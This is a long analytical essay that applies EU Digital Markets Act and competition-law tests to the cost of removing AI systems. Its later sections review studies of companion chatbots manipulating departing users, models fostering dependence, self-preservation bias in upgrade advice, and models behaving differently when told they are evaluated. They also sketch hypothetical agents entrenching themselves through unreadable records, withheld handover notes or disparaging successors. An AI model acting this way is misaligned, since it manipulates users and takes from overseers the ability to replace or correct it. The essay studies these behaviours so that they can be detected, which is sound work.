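Article 7 applies the same idea to messaging. If two services can exchange messages, people can leave one without persuading all their friends to move too. The gatekeeper must first support text and file sharing between two people, then group chats within two years of designation, and voice and video calls within four. It must keep the same level of security, including any end-to-end encryption it offers.

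Article 7 has a narrow reach in practice. It covers Meta's WhatsApp and Messenger but not Apple's iMessage, which the Commission declined to designate in 2024. Other services have to request the connection, and many have little interest in doing so. A small service that sells itself on privacy, for example, may not want to exchange messages with Meta. In November 2025 Meta announced its first two partners for WhatsApp, the little-known services BirdyChat and Haiket.

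### Circumvention and the remaining defences

Lawmakers expected gatekeepers to try to evade these duties, so Article 13 prohibits any behaviour that undermines compliance, whether contractual, commercial, technical or in interface design. A gatekeeper may not present choices in a biased way, make them unduly difficult or give worse service to people who exercise them. A phone maker that let users change their browser but asked them every morning whether they were sure could breach Article 13 without blocking the change.

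The Act also requires gatekeepers to get users' consent before combining their personal data across services. The European Commission found that for some gatekeepers more than 45% of users refuse, and in some situations as many as 90% do. People who would never have searched a settings menu for a way to refuse will often refuse when a screen requires an answer. In April 2025 the Commission decided that Meta had broken the Act by offering only consent or a paid subscription. Meta appealed, but in January 2026 it began to offer a third choice with less personalised advertising.

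A gatekeeper has far fewer defences than a dominant firm under Article 102. It can take measures to protect the integrity of its operating system or devices if they are strictly necessary and proportionate and it justifies them. For messaging, it can also invoke security and privacy. The Commission may also exempt it from a duty on grounds of public health or public security, or suspend a duty if, because of exceptional circumstances outside its control, complying would threaten the viability of its EU business.

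The Act has no general efficiency defence. Tyco won its American case by showing that its new sensors were a real improvement, but under the Act a gatekeeper cannot keep a feature to itself merely because the closed version works better. The gatekeeper can still make the improvement but must share access to it, which may make it less profitable.

### Apple's interoperability duties

The requirement of "effective interoperability" is vague, so the Act lets the Commission specify what a particular company must do. On 19 March 2025, six months after opening proceedings, the Commission adopted two binding decisions about Apple. One covered nine iPhone features used mostly with other devices, such as showing notifications on watches, pairing headphones and transferring files quickly over Wi-Fi. The other set out how Apple must handle developers' requests for access, including what technical documents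 it must provide and how quickly it must answer.

The US Justice Department, which complains about some of the same restrictions on watches, first has to prove that Apple has monopoly power.

In 2025, Apple asked the EU's General Court to annul the decisions. It argued that the rules single out one company, make it give its technology away and expose private information, such as the contents of notifications. The privacy argument has some merit, since Article 6(7) mentions the integrity of the system but not privacy. But anyone who connects a watch to see messages on it wants the watch to receive them. The main privacy concern is what the watchmaker may do with the messages afterwards, which data protection law already covers.

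Article 6(7) also has a loophole. A gatekeeper has to share only the features that its own products can use, so it can comply by withholding a feature from everyone. Apple has delayed several features in Europe, including iPhone Mirroring, which lets users see and control their phone from a Mac. It said it had found no safe way to open these features to other companies' devices. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether Apple is being cautious or using the delay as a bargaining tactic. Either way, European iPhone owners go without the features, and rivals do not benefit.

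### Measured effects

Browser makers have reported the most visible gains. The European Commission cites a 250% rise in new users at Aloha, a small browser company, and a doubling of Firefox's daily users on iPhones in Germany and France. These figures come from the companies and measure growth, not market share. If a browser used to gain 10,000 users a month and now gains 35,000, its new users have risen by 250%, but the effect on Apple would be very small. Still, the choice screens seem the likely cause, because several small browsers grew suddenly just after the screens appeared.

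Few people seem to use the data tools. The Commission counts "thousands" of users across the gatekeepers' platforms and about 40 outside companies that connect to them, while a service that only just met the Act's threshold would have 45 million users. The tools may still help people who don't use them, because a gatekeeper may treat its customers better once they can leave, but nobody has measured that effect. Many users may not know that the tools exist, and the Commission plans to do more to publicise them.

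The most promising change is a transfer tool that Apple and Google are building together. It moves messages, photos, passwords and data from other companies' apps between iPhones and Android phones. The companies released a test version in December 2025 and were due to complete the rollout in 2026. Apple also lets users move their history, bookmarks and passwords from Safari to another browser. People can now transfer an eSIM, the digital version of a SIM card, between the two kinds of phone.

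Businesses and consumer groups that answered the Commission's consultation mostly supported the data duties. Many also wanted stronger and faster enforcement, and some complained of misleading screens and of gatekeepers that comply only on paper.

A small study gives an idea of what the data tools leave out. *The “exit penalty”* (Yagi, 2026) describes moving about 120 accounts, mostly Yagi's own and a few belonging to family members, from an iPhone to an Android phone in early 2026. The move took five days and more than 25 hours of work, or about 12 minutes per account. Yagi recorded 34 problems. Of these, 11 required manual reconfiguration, nine involved data that moved only partly or not at all, and six arose because something depended on a particular device.

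Some of these problems were unrelated to exporting files. Yagi needed the original iPhone to remove a Suica card, which many Japanese people use to pay for trains. Yagi could export passwords, but the export did not include the second security step that many accounts require. The iMessage history did not transfer in a usable form, and the Apple Watch lost its main functions.

Yagi concludes that a gatekeeper can obey the Act and still impose an "exit penalty". The study is weak evidence for that. It covers one person's move in Japan, where the Act does not apply, before Apple and Google had finished their transfer tool. It also lacks a comparison with a move between two Android phones, which would have shown how much of the 25 hours comes with any change of phone. Logging in to 120 accounts again is tedious on any new phone, and a second security step would be less secure if anyone could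 copy it.

The study is more useful as a list of switching costs that data portability does not address. Even with a perfect export tool, users could still face costs from accessories, security checks and procedures that need the old device. Some of these costs might fall under Article 6(7) or Article 13, but the Commission would have to show that the gatekeeper had a duty to remove them.

### Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds

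The Act has covered cloud computing from the start, but in its first years no provider was designated a gatekeeper for cloud services. The Act's user thresholds suit services with millions of individual users, while cloud providers' customers are mostly businesses. On 18 November 2025 the Commission opened investigations into whether it should designate AWS and Microsoft's Azure anyway. It opened a third into whether the Act's duties would deal effectively with the cloud market's problems.

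The European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) announced on 25 June that both should become gatekeepers. The Commission cited their turnover and investment, their large and entrenched customer bases, and what appeared to be lock-in and high switching costs. It also said that AI tools and partnerships had become decisive in customers' choice of cloud. AI is increasing demand for cloud services, and the two firms appear to keep much of that demand within their own ecosystems.

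This would be only the second time the Commission had designated a service below the thresholds. The first was Apple's iPad operating system in 2024. That case was easier because the system had about eleven times the required number of business users and was close to the threshold for end users.

Amazon objected that the EU already regulates cloud switching through the Data Act, and that more rules would discourage investment. Microsoft complained that the Commission was ignoring the growing power of Google's cloud and its Gemini AI models, as Foo reports in *EU targets Amazon, Microsoft cloud units for Big Tech “gatekeeper” rules*.

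ICLE's more fundamental objection is that a gatekeeper stands between two groups, as an app store stands between developers and phone owners. A company that runs its website on AWS is buying computing power, much as it buys electricity or payroll software, and does not reach its customers through AWS in that sense. If an important supplier counted as a gatekeeper merely because companies depend on it, the Act would become a general law on economic dependence.

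This is the best argument against designation, and evidence of lock-in does not rebut it. High switching costs can show that a supplier's position is entrenched, which is the third condition, but not that the supplier is a gateway, which is the second. But lawmakers expressly put cloud computing on the list, and they would have had little reason to do so if selling computing power to businesses could never make a company a gateway. ICLE accepts that cloud services are eligible, and that the preamble refers to services that affect end users without necessarily dealing with them directly, but insists that the Commission still has to prove a bottleneck.

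ICLE is less convincing when it disputes that AWS and Azure are entrenched. It points to falling prices for a given quality, shifting market shares, lower switching costs, new competitors attracted by AI, and customers who use several clouds. But a company can use Azure for one program and AWS for another without being able to move either program. The CMA's findings of very little switching and persistently high returns also suggest that both are entrenched, at least in Britain. New AI firms may enter the market while AWS and Azure keep most of the new business.

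ICLE also notes that the CMA looked at the same firms and preferred voluntary commitments. That comparison has been weaker since October 2026, when the CMA wanted both firms to do more. ICLE's warning about predictions is stronger, because the General Court annulled the designation of Facebook Marketplace after finding that the Commission had not justified it properly. An unsupported prediction that AI will entrench AWS and Azure might not survive an appeal either.

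Even with a designation, customers might gain less than they expect. Article 6(6) protects switching between services on a platform, not between platforms, and Article 6(7) was written mainly with operating systems and virtual assistants in mind. The portability and termination duties would help, but they overlap with the Data Act. The Commission's third investigation is therefore as important as the designations.

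The Commission had aimed to decide by November 2026 whether to designate AWS and Azure as gatekeepers. In early October, *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that a draft decision was ready but could be delayed. The decision was delayed, and the Commission had still not announced a designation as of 6 December. *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA* (Pritchard, 2026) reported that two unnamed sources had told Reuters one was coming. If designated, Amazon and Microsoft would have six months to comply.

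### AI assistants

The Act has no category for AI models or chatbots, but it covers virtual assistants, which it defines as software that processes requests and, in response, gives access to other services or controls devices. An AI assistant that books a train or changes a phone's settings fits this definition well. A chatbot that only answers questions fits it poorly, though one that searches the web might count as a search engine.

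In April 2026, Article 6(3) applied to operating systems, browsers and Google Search, but not to any virtual assistant. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was a gatekeeper, so the Act gave their users no right to move their conversations to another service.

The Act reaches assistants more effectively through the phones they run on. Google must let Android users change defaults that steer them to its own services, and it must give other companies the same access to Android's features that its Gemini assistant has. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify what this access should include. This access matters because an assistant that cannot read the screen or act inside other apps will look worse than Gemini even if its model is better.

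Other duties apply to the data that AI services use. If a gatekeeper launches a separate AI service, it may need users' consent before feeding it personal data from a designated service. It also must not use the non-public data of businesses on its platform to compete with them, and the European Commission considers that this could cover competition in AI services. Data portability can help newcomers. The company Fabric, for example, lets people collect their data from large platforms and pass it to AI agents, so a new assistant can use that data from the start.

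Article 6(9) lets users take away data they provide or generate through their activity, which should include their messages and instructions to a designated assistant. Its wording does not settle whether the gatekeeper would also have to hand over what the assistant may have worked out over two years, such as how its user likes to write, which colleagues to copy in and which meetings to decline. Those conclusions may be worth more to the user than the messages themselves.

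## Evidence that AI systems and their makers raise the cost of removal

Someone who drops an AI assistant after two years may lose whatever it has worked out about them. The company may have made leaving harder by making that information difficult to export, and the assistant may have done so too, for example by pleading with the user to stay. But people build their work and habits around any useful tool, so leaving would be somewhat hard even if neither had done anything wrong. Company conduct is the easiest of these causes to check, because providers publish their export rules.

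### What users can take with them

Most people can download their ChatGPT history from the settings menu. According to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*, the file can take up to seven days to arrive, and the download link expires after 24 hours. The conversations come in JSON, a standard format other programs can read. Customers on the Business, Enterprise and Healthcare plans cannot export their own data and must ask their organisation's account administrator. People who merge a personal account into an employer's may not be able to export it afterwards.

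OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT can personalize its responses using saved memories, custom instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail, as well as chat history. OpenAI says the export contains chat history and "other relevant account data", but does not specify whether that includes saved memories.

Anthropic and Google get around this by giving users a prompt to paste into their old assistant, asking it to write out everything it remembers about them. The user then pastes the answer into Claude or Gemini. Anthropic's *Switch to Claude without starting over* advertises that this takes less than a minute. Its *Import and export your memory from Claude* says that imports are experimental and may fail, and that Claude may not keep personal details unrelated to work. People who leave Claude can export their memories in the same way, by asking Claude to write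 them out word for word.

Google's *Make the switch* (2026) introduced a similar tool in March. Gemini users can also upload their whole chat history from ChatGPT or Claude. But as of April 2026, Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* excluded the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. So people covered by the Digital Markets Act could not use the tool, although they could paste their memories into an ordinary chat.

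The copying method works in both directions, so an import tool built by one company also makes it easier to leave its rivals. But the method relies on the old assistant to give a complete answer. If the assistant leaves out a tenth of what it has stored, the user cannot easily tell.

For individuals, then, these companies' hold on data seems to make leaving only a little harder. Leaving may be harder for businesses, because a memory file does not transfer the software they have connected to the assistant or the instructions they have tuned to it.

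### When users say goodbye

The best-known evidence on model behaviour comes from companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or partners. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested six popular apps in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user in 200 short chats per app and said goodbye after four exchanges. Two of the researchers then classified the companion's reply.

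In five of the apps, 374 of 1,000 replies (37.4%) were emotionally manipulative. The share ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Some replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, others implied that the companion would suffer, and a few ignored the goodbye. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, produced no manipulative replies, so a companion app does not need them to function.

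De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether such replies work. They built an AI companion and had 1,161 people chat with it for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person received one of six replies at random and could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Companion's reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Further time in the chat |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a calm and peaceful day | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
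| Says it exists solely for the user and begs them to stay | 0.93 | 42 seconds |
| Objects that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
| Complains that it never got an answer | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
| Grabs the user by the arm | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
| Wants to say one more thing first | 3.60 | 98 seconds |

De Freitas and colleagues report that when people said they wanted to go, manipulative replies led them to send up to 14 times more messages. Where the effect was largest, people stayed about 80 seconds longer. Curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, seem to explain why they stayed. In a sample of people who kept typing after a manipulative reply, three quarters repeated that they wanted to go.

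Eighty seconds is a negligible switching cost. The experiment also measured how long people took to leave one chat, not whether they gave up the app. In a further experiment, the neediest and most forceful replies made people more inclined to stop using the app, so an app that uses them may lose users. The promise of one more thing had no such effect. It also kept people in the chat longest, so a company that tracks only how long people stay would have good reason to keep using it.

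De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether developers asked for these replies or they emerged from how the models were trained. Most of the apps earn more when people stay longer, which gives their makers a motive but does not prove that they planned the replies.

*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) studied people who had known their companions for much longer. Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in a romantic relationship with an AI, and 13 of them also shared parts of their chats. When one woman tried to break up with a companion on Character.AI, it replied that it would kill itself if she left. Another said goodbye to her Replika companion and then began to doubt her decision to delete the app. A third tried to give up Kindroid but went back because the characters seemed so alive.

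These people were trying to leave for good, so their accounts are more relevant to removal than the 80 seconds. But 16 volunteers cannot show how common such experiences are. Another user had created the companion that threatened suicide, basing it on a mentally ill character in a book, so the model may have been playing that role.

### Assistants that encourage dependence

Most people use general assistants rather than companions. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 language models with 660 prompts written to provoke six kinds of manipulative behaviour. One kind, user retention, appeared in 77% of replies on average, ranging from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B.

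Kran and colleagues counted a reply as "user retention" if the chatbot tried to build a friendship with the user, especially by misrepresenting what it was. They did not test whether it obstructed anyone who wanted to leave, so the name makes the result sound worse than it is. The prompts were also designed to elicit the models' worst behavior, and all of the models are now old.

Newer tests support the same conclusion. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) tested four models with 368 prompts based partly on how people talk to AI companions. All four encouraged companionship much more often than they set boundaries. But a single reply cannot show what happens when a user becomes more attached over a long conversation.

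*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) tested how chatbots respond when users treat them as human, grow attached to them or hand decisions over to them. An AI played four invented users, including a recently widowed retiree and a married lawyer, in 800 conversations of up to 12 turns with eight models that were free to the public in April 2026. The users began with ordinary requests, then gradually showed one of these behaviours or, in some conversations, all three. AI judges scored each reply from 0, for keeping a boundary, to 3, for actively encouraging the user.

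Average scores ranged from 0.14 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.99 for an older Grok model from xAI. When the invented person pushed in all three ways at once, scores rose significantly for the six models other than the two Claude models. In one conversation, a Grok model told a user to "come to me first—I'm always here, 24/7, no appointments".

These numbers should be treated with caution because the main judge was itself a Claude model. A second judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, ranked the eight models in almost the same order, so favouritism probably does not explain the ranking. But GPT-5.2's scores differed much less between models, with the highest average 2.4 times the lowest, compared with seven times for the Claude judge. Its scores also showed a significant rise in only four models.

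Models from the same company behaved similarly, regardless of size. Singh and colleagues infer that the companies' choices in the later stages of training matter more than model size. If so, company conduct and model behaviour are hard to separate, because the model produces the words that encourage dependence, but its maker has a good deal of control over how often that happens. None of these tests measured whether the encouragement made real users less able to leave.

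### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

User protests can make a popular AI model hard to remove, as OpenAI found in August 2025. On 7 August it made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and took GPT-4o away from most users. GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). Within hours, thousands of users were protesting, many under the hashtag #Keep4o. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* described complaints about broken workflows as well as more personal ones. OpenAI brought the model back within days. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later conceded that the company had botched the launch (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI 'totally screwed up' its GPT-5 launch*).

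OpenAI's second attempt to remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT succeeded. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had restored GPT-4o because some paying users needed more time to move their work and preferred the model's warmth. It had since made its newer models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, friendlier and easier to customise, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day.

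That share is small, but for a service with 500 million daily users, it would be half a million people. The small share also partly reflects OpenAI's decision to make another model the default. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT on 11 March, so anyone who had moved to it as a replacement in February had to move again within a month.

Developers who paid for direct access could keep using a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, but Wu notes that on 17 February OpenAI also withdrew the continually updated version, which had tracked the model in ChatGPT. Shortly before the retirement, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported on people trying to recreate the model themselves.

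*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English posts from the first protest. About 13% mentioned practical dependence, such as work built around GPT-4o, and 27% expressed attachment to it as a companion or friend. Many users also resented having no choice. One user ran a creative business with the model as a "partner" and called its sudden loss a huge blow.

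The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who were happy with GPT-5 had little reason to use the hashtag, so the percentages describe the protesters, not ChatGPT users in general. Wu collected far more posts, 61,846 from August 2025 to March 2026, but also through the hashtag. Wu concludes that a newer version is not necessarily an effective replacement for people who use the old one. That seems right even for people with no emotional attachment. A copywriter who has spent an hour adjusting each of 40 prompts to one model may have to spend another 40 hours adjusting them before a more capable model that responds differently is useful.

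Costs like these come mostly from reliance on a useful product, but GPT-4o's manner probably added to them. OpenAI reversed an update in April 2025 because it made the model too flattering, and later presented GPT-5 as less likely to foster unhealthy emotional reliance. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) relays one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. This could happen even if the model has no preference about its own future, because a warm style can make people fond enough of the model to protest its removal.

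The protest delayed OpenAI's plan by about six months. OpenAI could have switched GPT-4o off at any time, so the delay was a commercial decision, but it is an example of users' dependence changing what an AI's overseer did.

Lai and Wu studied posts, which cannot show whether the people who wrote them had lost skills. The copywriter might still write well without AI, only more slowly. Removing the AI would be much harder for someone who had forgotten how to write well, or for a company whose AI had written software that no employee understood. Those losses would matter more for removal than most of the complaints about GPT-4o, because switching to another model would not necessarily repair them.

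### What developers promise

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* acknowledged that retiring a model has downsides. Some users value a particular model even when newer ones are more capable, and researchers lose a model to study. Anthropic also considers it possible, though speculative, that models have interests of their own. It still has to retire models because the cost of keeping them available grows roughly in proportion to their number.

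Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every model it has released to the public, for at least as long as the company exists. It will also interview each model before retirement and record any preferences, but has not committed to acting on them. In a trial run, Claude Sonnet 3.6's responses were mostly neutral about its retirement but included a request for more support for users who had come to value particular models. Anthropic then published a page of advice for those users. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes the first full retirement under this process, on 5 January 2026.

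Keeping the weights should make removal easier, because an overseer who can bring a model back risks less by switching it off and can do so before being certain that it is necessary. Keeping them helps users less, since Anthropic has not promised to keep old models available to the public. The interviews could make removal harder in future if Anthropic began to act on models' preferences, because a model's stated wish to keep running would then count against retiring it.

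OpenAI made the replacement more like the original, which makes switching easier without keeping the old model. Neither company has done much about how a relationship with a chatbot should end. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), which draws on discussions in five online communities, finds that no major platform has deliberately designed for the loss of a companion. It proposes giving people a clear ending and guiding them towards human companionship.

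### Whether any model has done this to avoid removal

In tests, some models have taken harmful steps to avoid being replaced, and Anthropic cites this as one reason it handles the retirement of models carefully. The evidence on products in everyday use does not show that any model has made itself costly to remove in order to avoid replacement. To prove that one had, an investigator would have to show that the model took a step that raised the cost of removal, that its work did not require the step, and that it took the step because it expected to be removed.

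Companion apps come closest to showing an AI system making itself harder to remove, because their replies target people who are leaving. But a model could learn to plead with users simply because its training rewarded longer chats, or because the fiction it was trained on contains many lovers who plead. GPT-4o's users fought to keep it, but neither Lai nor Wu presents evidence that the model recruited them to do so.

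*The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a forum post, makes the bolder claim that some chatbot personas persuade their users to promote certain interests, including the creation of more such personas. Even if the pattern is real, it does not show that the personas have a motive. *Persona Parasitology*, a later discussion, distinguishes what a persona intends from how well it spreads. People copy chain letters even though the letters have no motives, and a persona that people enjoy sharing could survive in the same way.

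Nearly all of this evidence also concerns chatbots that talk to individuals. The freight company's scheduling agent would raise the cost of its removal through code, records and tasks, which these studies did not examine. Its motive might be easier to investigate, because a company can keep logs of what an agent read and did. If the agent had stored its records in an unreadable format from its first day, the most likely explanation would be careless design. The managers would have much better grounds to suspect that it was trying to avoid removal if it had switched to that format the morning after reading an email about its replacement.

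## Applying the exclusion tests to an AI's conduct

Managers can use logs to see that an agent changed its file format, but they still need a standard for judging the change. No published work appears to have applied competition law's tests to the conduct of an AI system itself, so the adapted tests below are a new proposal rather than settled law.

The closest parallel comes from company management. *Managerial Entrenchment* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1989) describes managers who choose investments that would make them costly for shareholders to replace, so that they can demand higher pay and get more freedom to set the company's strategy. Legal scholarship on AI has drawn on other fields too. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) uses administrative law, which has long dealt with agencies that know more than the legislatures and courts supervising them. *Governing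 AI Agents* (2025) examines the relationship between an agent and the person it acts for, and warns that ending that relationship may be impractical where it would cause large economic losses. Competition law can add a way to distinguish an agent's useful work from its obstruction.

### Translating the elements

| In competition law | For an AI system |
|---|---|
| Customer | The overseer |
| Rival | Any replacement, such as another model, a newer version, ordinary software or staff |
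| Dominance | The overseer has no workable alternative |
| Competition on the merits | Doing the assigned task well |
| Exclusionary conduct | Making replacement harder by some means other than doing the task well |
| Equally efficient competitor | A replacement that would do the task equally well but has never had the job |
| Objective justification | A reason that the overseer can check |

The translation of dominance to AI follows *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which notes that an organisation may keep legal authority over an AI system, and physical access to it, but find it hard to intervene because it "lacks a workable alternative". The laws on economic dependence fit this situation better than Article 102 does, and the Belgian definition fits especially well because it considers both the time and the cost of switching.

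Doing the task well must mean doing the task the overseer defined. An agent that schedules lorries competes on the merits when it gets them there on time, but not when it persuades its managers that a newer scheduler is unsafe. The European Commission takes a similar view of firms that disparage competing products, citing its 2024 decision on the drug company Teva. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) lists similar ways an AI model might try to avoid replacement, such as producing work designed to make its successor look inferior or creating conditions that make its continued use necessary.

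The equally efficient competitor also has a counterpart here, a newcomer that could do the job as well as the current AI agent if it had the same records and experience. Like Enel with its old customer contacts, an agent that has done a job for two years has records and experience that no newcomer could have. It is fine for the agent to use those records to do better work, but if it withholds them from its successor, it is using an advantage that came with the job to keep the job.

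### When an engineered cost is decisive

With A as the value of the current system and B as the value of the replacement, the earlier condition for lock-in was 0 < B − A < S. To find out whether the AI system's conduct is responsible, divide the switching cost S into an inherent part I and an engineered part X. The engineered part is decisive when:

I < B − A < I + X

Suppose a company's current AI system is worth €100,000 to it over the next two years, and a replacement would be worth €110,000. Testing the new system and retraining staff would cost €5,000. The company would switch, because the €10,000 gain exceeds the cost. But if the current system has added €20,000 to the cost of removing it, switching would cost €25,000 and the company would stay.

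| Value of the replacement | Inherent cost only (5) | Both costs (25) | Company's loss from the engineered cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 103 | Stays | Stays | 0 |
| 110 | Switches | Stays | 5 |
| 120 | Switches | Stays | 15 |
| 130 | Switches | Switches | 20 |

The engineered cost changes whether the company switches only in the two middle rows, but the company loses most in the last row, where it switches anyway and pays the extra 20. The formula therefore shows whether the conduct kept a replacement out, but it doesn't measure how much harm the conduct did.

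An engineered cost also lets the current system get worse before the company replaces it. With only the inherent cost, the company would replace the system once its value fell below 105, but with both costs it would wait until the value fell below 85. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) includes a similar effect in a formal model of companies that buy AI from vendors. Switching costs make monitoring less useful, because a buyer that finds a fault but cannot afford to leave has little leverage over the vendor.

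When the agent adds the switching cost, nobody may know yet what the replacement will be worth. European law handles this by judging conduct on the facts at the time and requiring only that it could exclude a rival. An overseer can do the same by considering which replacements are plausible. An engineered cost of 20 would keep out any replacement worth between 105 and 125, so it matters even if no better system exists yet.

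### Estimates from the system itself

The overseer may have to rely on the AI system for these figures, since it has the most information about the work. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) tested how far one can trust such advice. They gave 23 models 1,000 invented decisions about software upgrades, in each of which the new system scored slightly better on average than the old one. They put every decision to each model twice, once with the model as the deployed system facing replacement and once as the proposed successor.

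Thirteen of the 23 models gave contradictory recommendations in more than 40% of cases, favoring whichever system, old or new, they had been assigned to be. Across all 23, the rate ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4. Biased models in the old system's role often cited switching costs and operational risks that the scenario had not mentioned, but described the same costs as negligible when they were in the successor's role.

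Migliarini and colleagues call these costs fabricated, which is a little harsh because real upgrades have costs, and models judging as neutral outsiders also often kept the old system when the difference was small. The contradiction is better evidence of bias than the mention of costs. But a model told that it is the deployed system may be playing the role of an advocate. The models are also no longer current. A low rate does not prove good judgment either, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 also accepted replacement by some models with worse scores.

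An overseer can use the same method. If an agent estimates the cost of switching at €25,000 when it is the system in place and at €5,000 when it is the proposed replacement, the overseer should ask what explains the €20,000 difference. There may be a good reason for it. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models that researchers trained to value their own continued operation. These models argued against being replaced by citing accumulated context, working relationships and unfinished work, all of which a company can in fact lose.

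### Records only the agent can read

Suppose a lift-maintenance company uses an AI agent to record its repairs. Over two years the agent has logged 40,000 of them in a compact notation that no employee or other program can read. The notation saves €1,000 a year in computing costs. Keeping a readable copy would have cost €300 a year, but translating all the records now would cost €60,000.

The agent passes the "no economic sense" test, because the notation saves €1,000 a year whether or not anyone replaces the agent. It does much worse on the American and European tests. The saving may justify using the notation, but it doesn't justify failing to keep a readable copy, because the agent could have kept one and still saved €700 a year. The agent also fails the equally efficient competitor test, because a successor equally good at the work would start with a €60,000 disadvantage.

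There is little reason to apply a test as strict as Bronner here, because the records belong to the maintenance company and the agent has no investment of its own to protect. A software company in this position might invoke the test by arguing that it developed the notation solely for its own use. The agent's maker might have a better claim if the notation were its own trade secret.

A format can be unreadable without anyone intending it. According to *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026), developers usually build an agent's memory around local conventions, so moving it elsewhere means rewriting or translating it. *MemCollab* (2026) adds that a model can do worse with memory built from another model's work than with memory built from its own.

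But a private notation is rarely necessary. *Forage V2* (2026) reports that a weaker model given a stronger model's knowledge files, unchanged, could use the lessons without repeating the exploration behind them. In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) compared several ways of storing the same history. When the facts were in a fixed structure that both models shared, accuracy hardly changed if one model read what the other had written. With free-form notes, switching models changed accuracy by about 10 percentage points in one direction and 13 in the other, with one change a gain and the other a loss. They tested only two small models on artificial histories, but a maintenance log is well suited to a fixed structure.

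The best evidence would come from comparing the agent's behaviour with and without the prospect of replacement. Competition authorities make similar comparisons when they study a market before and after a firm's conduct, but they cannot rerun the market without that conduct. The company can restore an earlier copy of the agent and give it the same repairs to log, with every mention of a successor removed. If the agent still adopts the private notation, the prospect of replacement probably did not cause it. If the agent adopts the notation only after reading about a successor, the company has good reason to suspect that the prospect of replacement was the cause.

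The company would need to run the test many times, because an agent may choose differently each time. It should also make the test look like ordinary work. When Migliarini and colleagues told one reasoning model that it was being evaluated, its rate of contradiction fell from 33% to 20%.

### Missing handover notes

An insurance company's AI agent has spent a year learning how to handle unusual claims. It could have spent half an hour a week, or about 26 hours in all, writing down what it learned. Nobody asked it to, and it wrote nothing. A successor will need 400 hours to learn the same things.

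Most of the tests excuse the agent for leaving out the notes. It saved 26 hours by doing so, which made economic sense. American law rarely requires a firm to help its rivals, though the insurer would have a better argument if the agent had written notes for months and stopped when it heard about a successor. That would resemble Aspen Skiing, where a company ended an arrangement that had been working. The agent would also pass the Bronner test, because the notes are useful but not indispensable. A successor can work everything out again in 400 hours.

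These results follow from courts' reluctance to make competitors help each other, and the reasons for that reluctance mostly do not apply here. The agent and the insurer are not competitors who might collude, and the agent will not stop learning just because someone else may benefit from what it learns. An employer can ask a departing employee for handover notes without showing that they are indispensable. The overseer can therefore count the 374 avoidable hours as an engineered cost, because the definition includes costs a supplier declined to remove.

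It is harder to tell whether the agent could have written good notes. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) shows why a poor note proves little. Liu built 56 small text-based worlds, each with hidden rules that could be explained in 300 characters. One agent played eight rounds and remembered all of them. In a chain, eight agents each played one round and left a 300-character note for the next. All six models tested learned less in the chain. After eight rounds, the chain had got about as far as the single agent had after four.

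Most of the loss came from writing summaries of summaries. When the writers could consult the full record of earlier rounds, notes of the same length recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the worlds where the loss was largest. Telling the writers to record evidence or revise the previous note made little difference. Handing the work to a new agent caused no loss if the new agent received the complete record.

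The insurer can use this result to tell whether the agent was unable to write notes for its successor or just didn't write them. It can give the agent its full claims history and ask the questions a successor would need answered, such as when to send an inspector to a flooded house. If the agent cannot answer them, it had little to hand over. If it answers them well, it could have written the notes, although it may have left them out only because nobody asked. The insurer would need more evidence to show a motive, such as careful notes about everything except the work the successor would take over.

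### Deep integration

Suppose a warehouse operator's agent connects directly to 30 other programs. Orders now leave in two hours instead of six, but removing the agent would take four months. The faster service is worth €15,000 a year, and the connections add €20,000 to the cost of removal. If the operator uses the agent for three years before something better appears, it gains €45,000 and then loses at most €20,000.

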